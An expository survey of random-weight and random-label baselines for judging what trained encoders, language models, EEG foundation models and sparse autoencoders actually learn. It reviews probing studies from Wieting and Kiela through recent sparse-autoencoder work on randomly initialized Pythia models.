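Wieting and Kiela report that InferSent beat the best of three random encoders by 1.7 points on average. They picked the best random encoder separately for each task, which favours the control. The random LSTM is the closest match for a claim about training, because it has the same architecture as InferSent apart from the type of pooling. InferSent beats it by 2.8 points on average and wins on all ten tasks. Training the encoder helped, though by less than the resources it required might suggest. SkipThought's average is 0.4 points below that of the best random encoders, but it used older word vectors, so that comparison doesn't isolate the encoder's effect.

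### What the word vectors, the weight scale and the code contributed

When Wieting and Kiela also randomized the word vectors, the best score fell by an average of 5.4 points, about twice InferSent's gain over the random LSTM. The loss was 8.6 points on film-review sentiment but only 0.9 on paraphrase detection. A sentiment probe can't learn anything about a word from its random vector if the word is missing from the fitting data. In paraphrase detection, such a word can still help if it appears in both sentences, because its identical vectors show that the sentences overlap.

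The scale of the random weights could have changed the conclusion too. The random LSTM averaged 82.3 with Kaiming initialization but 69.4 with weights drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. InferSent would have beaten the first by 2.2 points and the second by 15.1. An LSTM passes its weighted sums through functions that level off at high and low values, so very large weights probably push many units to their limits. The random projection has no such functions, and its average stayed between 81.5 and 82.1 under all six initializations.

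A fault in InferSent's original code shows why the control should go through the same pipeline as the trained network. The code padded shorter sentences with zeros and included the zeros when it took the maximum, which replaced the negative values in those sentences' vectors with zero. In a set of product reviews, this affected 59% of the sentences. Of these, 82% were positive, compared with about 64% of the whole set, so the zeros helped a classifier predict sentiment. The same fault raised the random LSTM's score from 78.7% to 84.0%, above the 83.4% that InferSent reached without it. Comparing the published InferSent score of 86.3% with the corrected random LSTM score would have given a difference of 7.6 points instead of 4.7.

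### Tasks that require composition

The SentEval averages are weak evidence about composition, because the random projection ignores word order and still comes within three points of InferSent. Wieting and Kiela also ran probing tasks, some of which depend on order. In one, the probe has to detect whether two adjacent words have been swapped. The random projection scored at chance (49.8%), the random LSTM 55.2%, InferSent 57.3%, the echo state network 62.9% and SkipThought 69.4%.

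SkipThought looked no better than a random encoder on SentEval, but here it leads by 6.5 points. The ranking reverses on the task of identifying which word a sentence contains, where the random projection scored 97.1%, InferSent 93.5% and SkipThought 79.9%. Researchers testing for composition therefore need tasks on which a control that ignores word order fails, because otherwise they may miss what the encoder learned.

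### Why a random projection preserves information

Multiply a vector x by a random matrix with k rows, whose entries are independent normal draws with mean 0 and variance 1/k. Each of the k outputs has variance |x|²/k, so the squared length of the result is |x|² on average. It is a sum of k independent terms, so it varies less as k grows. The probability that it differs from |x|² by more than a fraction ε is at most

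2 exp(−k(ε²/2 − ε³/3)/2)

The projection is linear, so this also applies to the difference between two vectors, and therefore to the squared distance between them. N sentences form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. The failure probabilities for all pairs add up to less than 1 if

k ≥ 4 ln N / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, if the number of output dimensions k is large enough, at least one projection preserves every squared distance between the vectors to within a fraction ε. For 10,000 sentences and ε = 0.2, the lemma requires k to be at least 2,126. With k = 4,096, a random projection has at most about a 4 in 100 million chance of distorting any of the 50 million squared distances by more than 20%. The bound doesn't depend on the original number of dimensions, so the same k would work for vectors with a million entries.

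Projection also roughly preserves dot products, because they can be written in terms of squared lengths: a · x = (|a + x|² − |a − x|²)/4. If a linear probe with coefficients a can predict a property from x, a probe with coefficients Wa can predict it approximately from the projection Wx. Wieting and Kiela project up from 300 numbers to 4,096, which a linear probe can undo, so in their case the match can be exact.

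This explains why a random projection loses little, but not why it sometimes beats the original vectors. If the encoder takes the mean and applies no ReLU, the mean of the projected word vectors equals the projection of their mean. A linear probe on the 4,096-dimensional result can then compute only what a linear probe on the original 300-dimensional mean could. Any gain must come from a nonlinear step, such as max pooling or the ReLU, or from how the probe is fitted.

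A small example shows how a random nonlinear layer can help. Let x₁ be +1 in a plain sentence and −1 in a negated one, and let x₂ be +1 for "good" and −1 for "bad". The sentiment is the product x₁x₂, since "not bad" is positive. No linear probe on x₁ and x₂ gets all four combinations right. Now add ReLU units with random weights w₁ and w₂. Each one computes

max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2, where z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

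The term |z| equals |w₁ + w₂| when x₁ and x₂ are the same and |w₁ − w₂| when they differ, so it depends only on the product x₁x₂. A linear probe can combine a few such units so that the z/2 terms cancel, leaving the product. The probe can therefore read negated sentiment from units that were not trained to represent it. More inputs allow many more combinations, and a wider random layer covers more of them.

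### Matching the output dimension

A wide output therefore gives the probe an advantage that does not come from training the encoder. InferSent beats the 300-dimensional pooled word vectors by 4.7 points on average, but it beats a random projection of its own width by only 2.7, so about two fifths of its apparent gain disappears with the matched control. Wieting and Kiela therefore recommend comparing an encoder with a random projection of the same dimension, a randomly initialized version of the encoder, or both.

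The random encoder also must not be wider than the trained one. As the random encoders' output grew from 512 to 24,576 numbers, scores mostly rose, although some fell at the top of the range. On question type, the echo state network went from 87.9% at 4,096 numbers to 92.2% at 24,576, overtaking InferSent's 90.8%. A researcher free to choose the control's width could therefore have made InferSent win or lose on this task. Expanding InferSent's output to 24,576 numbers with a random projection didn't restore its lead on question type, where it scored 90.6%, and gave mixed results on the other tasks.

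Width also affects how easily a probe overfits. A linear probe with 4,096 coefficients and an intercept can fit any labelling of 4,097 points that don't all lie on one hyperplane. Perfect accuracy on the sentences used to fit it would then be meaningless, so only accuracy on new sentences can support the claim.

### How much data the probe receives

The amount of data used to fit the probe can change the increment more than width does. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compared untrained LSTMs with LSTMs trained on four tasks, including translation and next-word prediction. The untrained weights came from the same distribution used to initialize training, except that the biases were set to zero. For each word, the probe, a neural network with one hidden layer, predicted a grammatical label from the LSTM's state. The labels were either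 45 parts of speech or 1,327 supertags, which describe how a word can combine with its neighbours and almost determine the structure of the sentence.

The labelled data are about 50,000 newspaper sentences, including some held out for testing. The researchers fitted the probe on the full standard training split, then on 10% and 1% of its sentences. The table compares the first layer of the better of two untrained LSTMs with the better layer of a bidirectional language model trained on 63 million sentences. The baseline gives each word its most frequent label in the fitting data, regardless of context.

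| Probe data | Parts of speech: untrained | Trained | Baseline | Supertags: untrained | Trained | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93.8 | 96.9 | 89.9 | 85.4 | 93.1 | 71.6 |
| 10% | 90.6 | 96.1 | 88.6 | 77.0 | 90.1 | 68.3 |
| 1% | 74.5 | 94.8 | 81.8 | 62.0 | 83.9 | 62.3 |

With all the data, training seems to add only 3.1 points on parts of speech. With 1% of the data, it adds 20.3 points, and the untrained LSTM does worse than the context-free baseline.

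Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe on the untrained network was memorizing which labels go with which combinations of words. This would require the LSTM's state to contain information about neighbouring words, so they trained a probe to identify the word a fixed number of steps away, among about 1,000 moderately common words. Untrained LSTMs did better than every trained one. Grammar was easier to read from the trained networks even though neighbouring words were harder to identify, so word identity alone can't explain their success. The untrained network's sharp drop in accuracy with less training data fits the memorization explanation, but the word-identification test doesn't prove it.

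Both networks carry information about grammar, but a probe needs far fewer examples to extract it from the trained one. A single comparison with plenty of probe data would have hidden most of this effect. Researchers making a claim about training should therefore report the gain over the untrained network at several amounts of probe data.

Unlike Wieting and Kiela, Zhang and Bowman randomized the word vectors along with the rest of the network, so their increments include the trained vectors' contribution. Their scores for the embedding layer alone indicate the size of that contribution. With all the data, trained and random vectors gave almost the same part-of-speech accuracy. With 1% of it, the trained vectors scored 89.7% and the random ones at most 79.5%. Half of the 20-point gap in the table could therefore be present before the LSTM processes the sentence.

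In most of the trained models, the first layer predicted parts of speech better than the second. The untrained LSTMs showed the same pattern, at about 94% and 90%, so it doesn't require training.

### The same control for recordings of brain activity

Transformers, which learn their embeddings and layers together, have since largely replaced these LSTM encoders. But researchers in other fields are again asking how much a frozen encoder gains from training. One such field is electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp. Several groups have pretrained large general-purpose encoders on thousands of hours of EEG. These encoders have no ready-made input vectors to keep, so researchers randomize the whole network. They then use simple features of the signal, such as its power in standard frequency bands, to measure how much the input itself supplies.

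In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, Zare (2026) tested five pretrained encoders and ran random controls for two of them, REVE and BIOT. The pretrained and random encoders in each comparison had the same inputs and the same type of probe. The scores are AUROCs. For two classes, the AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

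| Task | Encoder | Pretrained | Random | Difference | Simple classical features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mild impairment or dementia (CAUEEG) | REVE | 0.570 | 0.667 | −0.097 | 0.734 |
| Alzheimer's or healthy (ds004504) | BIOT | 0.836 | 0.835 | +0.001 | 0.806 |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia (ds004504) | BIOT | 0.687 | 0.633 | +0.054 | 0.671 |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia (ds004504) | REVE | 0.767 | 0.574 | +0.193 | 0.671 |
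| Seizure or no seizure (CHB-MIT) | REVE | 0.793 | 0.691 | +0.102 | 0.700 |

The random encoder beat the pretrained one on CAUEEG, a set of 1,187 recordings from a Korean hospital, and practically tied with it on distinguishing Alzheimer's patients from healthy controls. An enhanced set of classical features scored 0.835 on the Alzheimer's task, the same as both versions of BIOT. On CAUEEG, the simple features scored 0.734 and beat all five pretrained encoders, although Zare calculated that score on different splits from those in the random comparison. Two further tasks, on abnormal EEG and sleep, had no random control.

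The random encoder was ahead on CAUEEG by 0.092 to 0.102 in each of three runs, but this may not reflect what REVE learned. Zare standardized the recordings in the other tasks but not the CAUEEG recordings, which were in volts. EEG signals measure only tens of millionths of a volt. With such small inputs, a pretrained network's learned constants could dominate its activations, while a random network with zero biases might suffer less. Zare does not settle on a cause. The BIOT tie is also uncertain, because it comes from one random draw and the interval for the difference runs from −0.046 to +0.060.

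On seizures, Zare also tried a random projection of the signal itself, which scored only 0.505. Linear projection preserves the information, but a linear probe can't easily extract it. A brain rhythm can start at any point in its cycle, so its positive and negative values tend to cancel in a weighted sum. Its strength depends on squared values, which require a nonlinear step. The random network includes such steps, which probably explains its score of 0.691. If Zare had used only the random projection as a control, pretraining would have appeared to add 0.288 instead of 0.102.

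A broader comparison, *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026), probed six encoders, using validation data to choose the layer. Random weights matched or beat pretrained ones for three of six encoders on sleep stages, three of six on emotion, two of five on imagined movement and one of six on responses to events. Power in five frequency bands beat every encoder on emotion and imagined movement. Scores from two random draws of the same network differed by 0.030 on average and by at most 0.115, so a small difference between pretrained weights and a single random draw is weak evidence about the effect of pretraining.

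Jeon and colleagues also reduced the probe's data to 10%. A similar reduction had revealed a large benefit of training in Zhang and Bowman's LSTMs, but it didn't here. The pretrained encoders' advantage grew by more than 0.02 in only five of 18 comparisons, and it ended up positive in only two of those.

Some EEG studies use "random initialization" to mean training the network on the task from random weights, which is a different control. *Matched-Input Estimates Differ in Sign Across Architectures* (2026) reports this control for the encoder CBraMod on imagined movement. Accuracy was 34% from random weights, 39% with frozen pretrained weights and 48% after fine-tuning the pretrained weights, where chance is 25%. The 34% reflects how well the architecture learns from a few hundred labelled trials. It doesn't show what a probe could decode from the random network before any training, so it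 can't replace a control that keeps the random weights frozen.

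## Probing language models for sentiment, grammar and geography

A language model's embeddings and layers are trained together, so anyone building a random control has to decide whether to keep the trained embeddings. An appendix to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes three probing experiments that differ on this point. In two of them, the researchers redrew every weight of BERT, a 12-layer model trained mainly to fill in missing words. In the third, they kept the trained embeddings of Pythia-160M, one of the smallest Pythia models, and redrew the rest. All three experiments used 100 random networks and the Monte Carlo test.

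### Sentiment

The first experiment used 1,000 sentences from IMDb film reviews. For each layer of BERT, the researchers averaged the activations over the tokens in a sentence and fitted a linear probe to predict whether the sentence was positive or negative. They used tenfold cross-validation, fitting the probe on 900 sentences and testing it on the other 100, then repeating this until every sentence had been tested once.

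Every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer differed significantly from the random networks. The presence claim still holds, since the activations carry information about sentiment. The result also supports the architecture claim, because random layers on top of random embeddings can score well too. It neither supports nor refutes the training claim. At the 0.05 level, a trained layer fails the test if just five of the 100 random networks match or beat it, even if the other 95 score far lower.

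This looks more like a weak test than an absence of learning. BERT's activations have 768 numbers per token, so the probe fits 768 coefficients and an intercept to 900 sentences. If the points have no special alignment, such a probe can perfectly fit almost every possible labelling of them. The share it can fit equals the probability of getting at most 768 heads in 899 fair coin flips. Without a strong penalty on its coefficients, the probe will fit the quirks of its 900 sentences in any network, and the errors this causes can hide a real difference between networks.

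The test sentences add noise too. An accuracy of 75% measured on 1,000 sentences has a standard error of about 1.4 points. This noise causes part of the spread among the random networks, and only more test sentences would reduce it. With only 100 random networks, no layer could pass the simplest correction for testing all 12 layers.

Other evidence suggests that training does help with sentiment. The trained network's advantage over the random ones, measured as an effect size, grew clearly towards BERT's later layers. Scores on film-review sentiment fell by 8.6 points when Wieting and Kiela replaced trained word vectors with random ones. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on using probes to detect whether a model has seen a benchmark in training, describes a negative probing result as weak evidence of absence. The same caution applies when a trained network fails to beat random ones.

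Training also has little to add on this task, because word counts alone often reveal the sentiment. To check whether BERT learned more than word counts, a researcher could test it on negated sentences such as "not bad at all".

### Parts of speech

For the second experiment, the researchers took 500 sentences from CoNLL-2003, a labelled collection of news text, and fitted probes to predict each token's part of speech. They again redrew all of BERT's weights at random for comparison. Probe accuracy in the trained network peaked in the middle layers. Only these layers stayed significantly above the random networks, and their lead over those networks was much smaller than their lead over always guessing the most common label.

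The result supports the training claim for the middle layers. It also counts against using the full margin over guessing to measure what training contributed at any layer. But it can't establish that the middle layers work out grammar from context, because the control also lacks trained embeddings. Some of the middle layers' advantage over the control could come from embeddings that already place nouns near other nouns. A second control that keeps the trained embeddings would separate the two contributions.

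The tie in the other layers is also ambiguous, because probes on two networks can reach the same accuracy in different ways. One probe might memorize which tag goes with which word, while the other uses a grammatical feature that applies to many words. An experiment with random labels can help distinguish these cases.

### Control tasks with random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, randomized the labels instead of the weights. They gave each distinct word a random part of speech, drawn with roughly the real frequencies, and used that tag wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might be a preposition in every sentence. Since the tags have no linguistic meaning, a probe can predict them only by recognizing words and memorizing their tags. Hewitt and Liang called this a control task and defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the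 real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

If the labels were shuffled separately for each token, the same word would have different tags in the fitting and test sentences. Memorizing them wouldn't help, so accuracy should fall to about the level of guessing. If it didn't, the researcher would suspect a leak between the two sets. The control task instead gives each word one fixed tag, so memorization helps on new sentences and the task measures how much the probe can memorize.

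Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language model with two LSTM layers. On the first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The second probe is practically no better at grammar, and it could have got its score largely by memorizing words.

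Hewitt and Liang used both a control task, which changes only what the probe has to learn, and a random-weight control, which changes only the network. Their random network was an untrained LSTM that received ELMo's trained word vectors, so it is an embeddings-kept randomization. The table gives the linear probe's results, with two of the random-tag scores calculated from the published accuracy and selectivity.

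| Activations | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM, trained word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

A probe on ELMo's second layer beats one on the untrained LSTM by only 0.3 points on real part-of-speech tags, but it is 10.5 points worse at the control task, memorizing random tags. It identifies parts of speech just as well with less access to the identity of individual words, so it probably relies on grammatical information that training made easier to extract. The small gain on real tags therefore doesn't show that training added nothing to this layer. Comparing only real-task accuracy could also miss learning in BERT's outer layers, and running the control task on both the trained and the random networks would test this.

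A harder task can show the difference without random labels. When the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, it scored 79.9% on the untrained LSTM, 89.7% on ELMo's first layer and 84.5% on its second.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb but a control task gives it only one tag. The best solution is then pure memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works through prompts and found that it scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it look like the least selective probe in the study, but the researchers' other tests suggested the opposite. They concluded that it might be wrong to assume that only the probe can be responsible for success on random tags.

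The table above also casts doubt on this assumption. The same kind of linear probe scores 75.7% on one set of activations and 65.2% on another, so the activations affect how easy memorization is. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the representation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative that doesn't require tuning the probe on control tasks. It measures the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, so a probe that needs a lot of data or a complicated rule gets a worse score even if its final accuracy is high.

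Recent studies design their random labels to rule out a specific shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, with average AUROC gains of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) used a control task to reject six apparent discoveries of object-colour information. In one model, the probe scored 82.4% on real labels but 88.2% on random ones.

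*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses two randomized controls. One shuffles the labels used to fit the probe, and the other multiplies the trained model's activations by a random matrix that reduces them to 64 numbers. As the paper points out, the second control measures how much information survives compression and isn't a chance baseline. It also can't replace a network with random weights, because the compressed activations still come from the trained model and keep much of what it learned.

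*Learning to Read Out* (2026) comes closer to testing the effect of training by running the same probes at 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M, which shows how the score changes during training. At each checkpoint, it shuffles the labels only among tokens with similar frequency, length and other surface features to test whether those features explain the score.

### Space and time

The third experiment in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* revisits a well-known claim from *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) that language models learn linear representations of where places are and when events happened. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as evidence that the models learn coherent representations of the world rather than just a large set of superficial statistics, and they called the representations basic ingredients of a world model.

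In "Language Models Represent Space and Time", Gurnee and Tegmark ran 39,585 place names from around the world through Llama-2 and Pythia models. They then fitted a ridge regression probe to predict latitude and longitude from the activations at the last token of each name. On places not used to fit it, the probe on Llama-2-70b reached an R² of 0.911, so it explained about 91% of the variance in the coordinates. Five other datasets covered places in the United States and New York, and the dates of historical figures, artworks and news headlines.

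Gurnee and Tegmark ran several controls:

- They tried a nonlinear probe, which raised R² only from 0.911 to 0.926. Nearly all the information the probes could find was therefore linearly readable.
- They left out whole countries when fitting the probe. A model might have one feature for each country and no map, and a probe could then build the map by assigning each country its average latitude and longitude. Their error measure was the share of places whose predicted position fell closer to the true location than the prediction for the target place did. For Llama-2-70b, it rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was missing, still much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. They considered this only weak evidence for a map, since features for larger regions could have the same effect.
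- They left out whole types of place, such as natural landmarks. The error rose from 0.113 to 0.147, so the probe mostly worked across types.
- They put ten random tokens before each name, which lowered accuracy considerably.
- They looked for individual units whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. Some of these units tracked location or date well, and the researchers also changed the activations of such units to test whether the model used them.

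These controls test the form of the representation, its robustness and its use. None of them replaces the weights, so they can't separate what the transformer layers add from what the embeddings supply. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and with model size, which suggests that the layers contribute. But the larger Llama-2 models also give the probe more numbers per token, 8,192 in the largest against 4,096 in the smallest.

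*The Dead Salmons* built a random-weight control for Pythia-160M by keeping the trained embeddings and randomizing the weights of the transformer layers. A probe on the embeddings alone reached an R² of about 0.45, and after the last random layer it still reached about 0.38. The early trained layers scored only slightly better than the random ones, but by the last layer the trained network was about 25 standard deviations above the control's mean. The whole R² therefore can't be credited to the trained layers, because the embeddings alone can account for most of a score of 0.4 or 0.5.

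The size of the 25-standard-deviation gap in R² depends on how much the random networks' scores vary. The gap would be 0.05 if their standard deviation were 0.002, and 0.15 if it were 0.006.

### Keeping or redrawing the embeddings

The embeddings-kept control tests only what Pythia's trained layers add to its embeddings. It can't test whether Pythia learned geography, because the embeddings are also a product of training. At the embedding layer, the trained network and all 100 controls are identical, so the increment is zero however much geography the embeddings contain.

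Embeddings can pick up geography from which words appear together in text. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) predicted coordinates from static word vectors such as GloVe, which give each word one fixed vector and use no transformer. It also measured how similar each frequent word was to the names of thousands of places. For some words, this similarity correlated with latitude or longitude at up to 0.45, although none of the words states a coordinate.

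*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for this. Suppose that how strongly two place names are associated in text depends only on the distance between the places. The main patterns in the table of associations are then waves across the map. If the waves that change gradually from one region to the next have the largest weights, they dominate the word vectors, and a linear probe can add them up to approximate a steady gradient such as latitude. The months of the year form a circle for a similar reason, and the circle remains even after all direct co-occurrences between months are removed from the data.

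To test whether training taught the model any geography, the researcher has to redraw the embeddings at random too. A probe on this fully random model can still score above zero, because some place names share informative words. About a quarter of the names in Gurnee and Tegmark's world dataset originally ended in a state or province, and Gurnee and Tegmark rearranged these into forms like "Iowa's Dallas County". A probe can learn from other places in Iowa to associate the random vector for "Iowa" with coordinates in that area. The fully random control measures how well the probe can predict location from such shared words.

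With both controls, the total increment splits into two parts:

trained − fully random = (trained − embeddings kept) + (embeddings kept − fully random)

Suppose a probe on the last layer reaches an R² of 0.55 in the trained network, 0.38 when the layers are random but the trained embeddings are kept, and 0.10 when all the weights are random. Training then adds 0.45. Of this, 0.17 depends on the trained layers, and 0.28 is available from the trained embeddings even after they pass through random layers.

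This split understates what the embeddings contain, because the random layers obscure some of it. In the actual experiment, R² fell from 0.45 in the embeddings to 0.38 after the random layers. A trained last layer with an R² of 0.42 would beat the control while making geography harder to read than in the embeddings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concludes that Pythia eventually encodes space beyond the geometry in its embeddings. To support that, the trained layer has to beat the embeddings' 0.45, not just the control's 0.38.

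The choice of tokens also affects how much the layers add to the probe's score. *The Dead Salmons* experiment averaged the activations over all the tokens in a name, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark used only the last one. For "Caspian Sea", the average includes the vector for "Caspian". The last token, "Sea", has an embedding that fits hundreds of places, so the layers have to bring in the information from "Caspian". Averaging therefore raises the embedding baseline and probably shrinks the increment from the layers. Because of this difference and the small size of Pythia-160M, we can't use the experiment to work out how much of Llama-2-70b's score of 0.911 came from its layers.

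Neither random control can show whether a model has a map of the world or only a large store of word associations. Redrawing all the weights removes both, and keeping the embeddings preserves some associations but none that the layers learned. Static word vectors trained on a comparable amount of text are a better baseline because they contain learned associations without any transformer layers. Even if the model clearly outperformed them, its layers could have either computed a map or stored more detailed associations, so Gurnee and Tegmark's tests on missing countries would still be needed.

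## Sparse autoencoders trained on random transformers

A probe can only detect a property that the researcher chose and labelled in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It breaks a layer's activations into thousands of candidate features, and the researcher then works out what each one stands for. With this method, she can randomize either the language model or the autoencoder she uses to analyse it.

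A sparse autoencoder is a small network with one very wide hidden layer. Researchers train it to reproduce a language model's activations while letting only a few hidden units be active at a time. Its first half, the encoder, computes a value for every hidden unit. In the TopK version, it then keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activations x from what is left:

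x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here zⱼ is the value of hidden unit j, dⱼ is a direction (a vector the same length as x) and b is a constant. Researchers call each hidden unit a feature and say it fires on a token when its value there is nonzero. The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a reconstruction no better than always using the average x.

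The method is based on the superposition hypothesis, which is that a network may store more features than its activations have dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions, provided that only a few are active at once. If this is right, the autoencoder might recover these directions, and each would correspond to one concept.

### Scoring features automatically

An autoencoder can have hundreds of thousands of features, too many for people to interpret by hand, so researchers use a language model. Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and used Llama-3.1-70B. They first gave it the passages on which a feature fired most strongly, and it generated an explanation, such as "the colour black". They then gave it other passages with some tokens marked, and it had to predict from the explanation alone whether the feature had fired on those tokens. The score for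 this "fuzzing" test is an AUROC, so guessing gives 0.5.

A high score means that a description in words predicts where the feature fires. Many researchers also take it as evidence that the autoencoder has found something the language model learned. That is a claim about the effect of training, so testing it requires a random network for comparison.

### Pythia with random weights

Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with its initial checkpoint and with two moment-matched redraws, one of which kept the trained embeddings. A fourth comparison, the noise control, kept the trained weights but gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred.

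The three random networks scored about as well as the trained one, and only the noise control fell to about the level of guessing. Apart from the noise control, scores rose with model size. How they changed with depth varied between models:

| Pythia model | Features per autoencoder | Interpretability score in deeper layers |
|---|---|---|
| 70M | 32,768 | Falls |
| 160M | 49,152 | Falls |
| 410M | 65,536 | Falls |
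| 1B | 131,072 | No overall fall |
| 6.9B | 262,144 | Falls in the trained network |

The paper's scores for a few individual features of the largest model give a rough idea of the size of that last drop. Ten features from layers 0 to 16 of the trained network average 0.92, and six from layers 20 to 28 average 0.75.

Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar in trained and random networks. The results held when the autoencoder had ten times as much training data or a different number of features. One of these checks casts doubt on the interpretability score. On Pythia-1B, an autoencoder with only twice as many features as activations reconstructed the activations much worse than the full-sized one, but its features scored about as well.

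Researchers also often replace a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and check how much worse the language model gets at predicting text. This measure can't be used to compare trained and random transformers. A random transformer predicts text very badly with either version, so the autoencoder has no performance to preserve. It is the only standard measure here that depends on what the language model does with its activations.

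Heap and colleagues first posted the paper in January 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. In that version, they suggested that autoencoders provide limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. In the retitled version, they claim only that high average scores don't prove the features reflect learned computation, and they explicitly leave open the possibility that autoencoders capture more in trained networks than in random ones. The narrower claim fits the evidence better, because very different features can have similar average scores.

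### Why a random network has features to find

Most of the random networks' features seem to come from the input. The paper shows three features for each random network, along with their strongest examples, and nearly all of these features activate on a single word or fragment, such as "trainers", "papers", "small", "tasks" or "Stark".

One would expect this from the way text enters the network. A token is already a sparse code, since exactly one of about 50,000 vocabulary entries is active. The embedding matrix turns that entry into a fixed vector, even in a random network. In Pythia-6.9B this vector has 4,096 dimensions, and random vectors with that many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The closest of 50,000 other tokens typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.07. If all the vectors have length 1, a feature that points along the vector for "dreadful" therefore has a value of 1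 on that word and almost 0 on any other, so a modest threshold is enough to make it respond only to "dreadful".

Random layers don't destroy this. The toy model in the paper writes the input as x = Dz + noise, where z is a list of mostly zero features and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

Multiplying by W keeps the same sparse features but changes their directions from D to WD. This doesn't carry over exactly to a transformer, which also has nonlinear steps and mixes in information from other tokens. But each layer adds its result to its input, which helps preserve the original token vector.

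The size of the autoencoder may also matter. Heap and colleagues suggest that scores rise with model size because features in a larger autoencoder can be more specific. The autoencoder for Pythia-6.9B has about five features per vocabulary token, while the one for Pythia-70M has fewer features than tokens. This difference fits their explanation, but they didn't test it.

The noise control scores near chance because its tokens have no fixed vectors. The autoencoder still produces features and the language model writes explanations for them, but no explanation about words can predict where the features fire. The 16 individual scores published for this control average 0.49.

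The noise control is therefore easy to beat. Its low score confirms that the scoring pipeline doesn't give everything a high score, but any network that preserves token identity should do better. So although random networks scored closer to the trained network than to the noise control, this is only weak evidence that they resemble the trained network. A more demanding baseline would use no network, only one feature per token, each explained as "fires on this token" and scored with the same test.

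The random layers may also add sparsity. Heap and colleagues generated toy data with 512 sparse features represented in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time. They compared it with Gaussian data that had the same mean and standard deviation. An autoencoder needed far fewer active features to reconstruct the sparse data than the Gaussian data. They then passed both datasets through a small random network with one hidden layer, and the difference mostly disappeared because the outputs from both could be reconstructed sparsely. Word vectors also became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through such a network.

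A good sparse reconstruction isn't good evidence that the activations were built from sparse features. Heap and colleagues don't settle whether preserved or added sparsity matters more in real random transformers, though the features they print suggest that preserved token identity accounts for much of the interpretability score.

### Why the redraws looked more like the trained network

Both moment-matched redraws resembled the trained network more closely than the initial checkpoint did. The difference was clearest in larger models and in the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute feature values. Heap and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the weights' norms, which the redraws preserve and which may change a lot during training.

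That is plausible, since larger weights can produce larger activations, which take larger feature values to reconstruct. But then the resemblance in the L1 norm would mostly reflect scale. Explained variance doesn't change when all activations grow by the same factor, so a resemblance there would need another explanation, such as the effect of weight size on attention.

The few printed examples don't fit the idea neatly. In layer 12 of Pythia-6.9B, the one feature shown for each network has a maximum activation of 8.0 in the trained network, 13.1 in the initial checkpoint and 46 in the redraw that kept the embeddings. We can't infer the average from one feature per network, but these values are a reminder that matching weight norms doesn't guarantee matching activation scale. A direct test would be to rescale each matrix of the initial checkpoint to its trained norm and train the autoencoders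 again.

### Entropy over tokens

If random networks mostly yield single-token features, a measure of how many tokens a feature responds to should tell them apart from trained ones. Heap and colleagues take the passages on which a feature fires most strongly, add up its activation on each token t, and divide by the total to get a share pₜ. The token entropy is

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

A feature that fires only on "record" has an entropy of 0, while one that fires equally on eight tokens has log₂ 8, or 3 bits. The published values for individual features are all below 1, even when a feature fires on many different words, so the researchers evidently rescaled them.

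Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained networks, stayed low in the random networks, and was high throughout in the noise control. The table shows some of the features published for Pythia-6.9B.

| Network | Layer | What the feature fires on | Score | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 4 | "Black" | 0.993 | 0.096 |
| Trained | 20 | Parts of celebrities' names, such as "Dunham" and "Jolie" | 0.900 | 0.639 |
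| Trained | 28 | Mentions of Procter & Gamble | 0.713 | 0.423 |
| Redraw, embeddings kept | 16 | "Record" | 0.969 | 0.001 |
| Redraw, embeddings kept | 4 | "Scar", including in "Oscar" and "scarred" | 0.620 | 0.347 |
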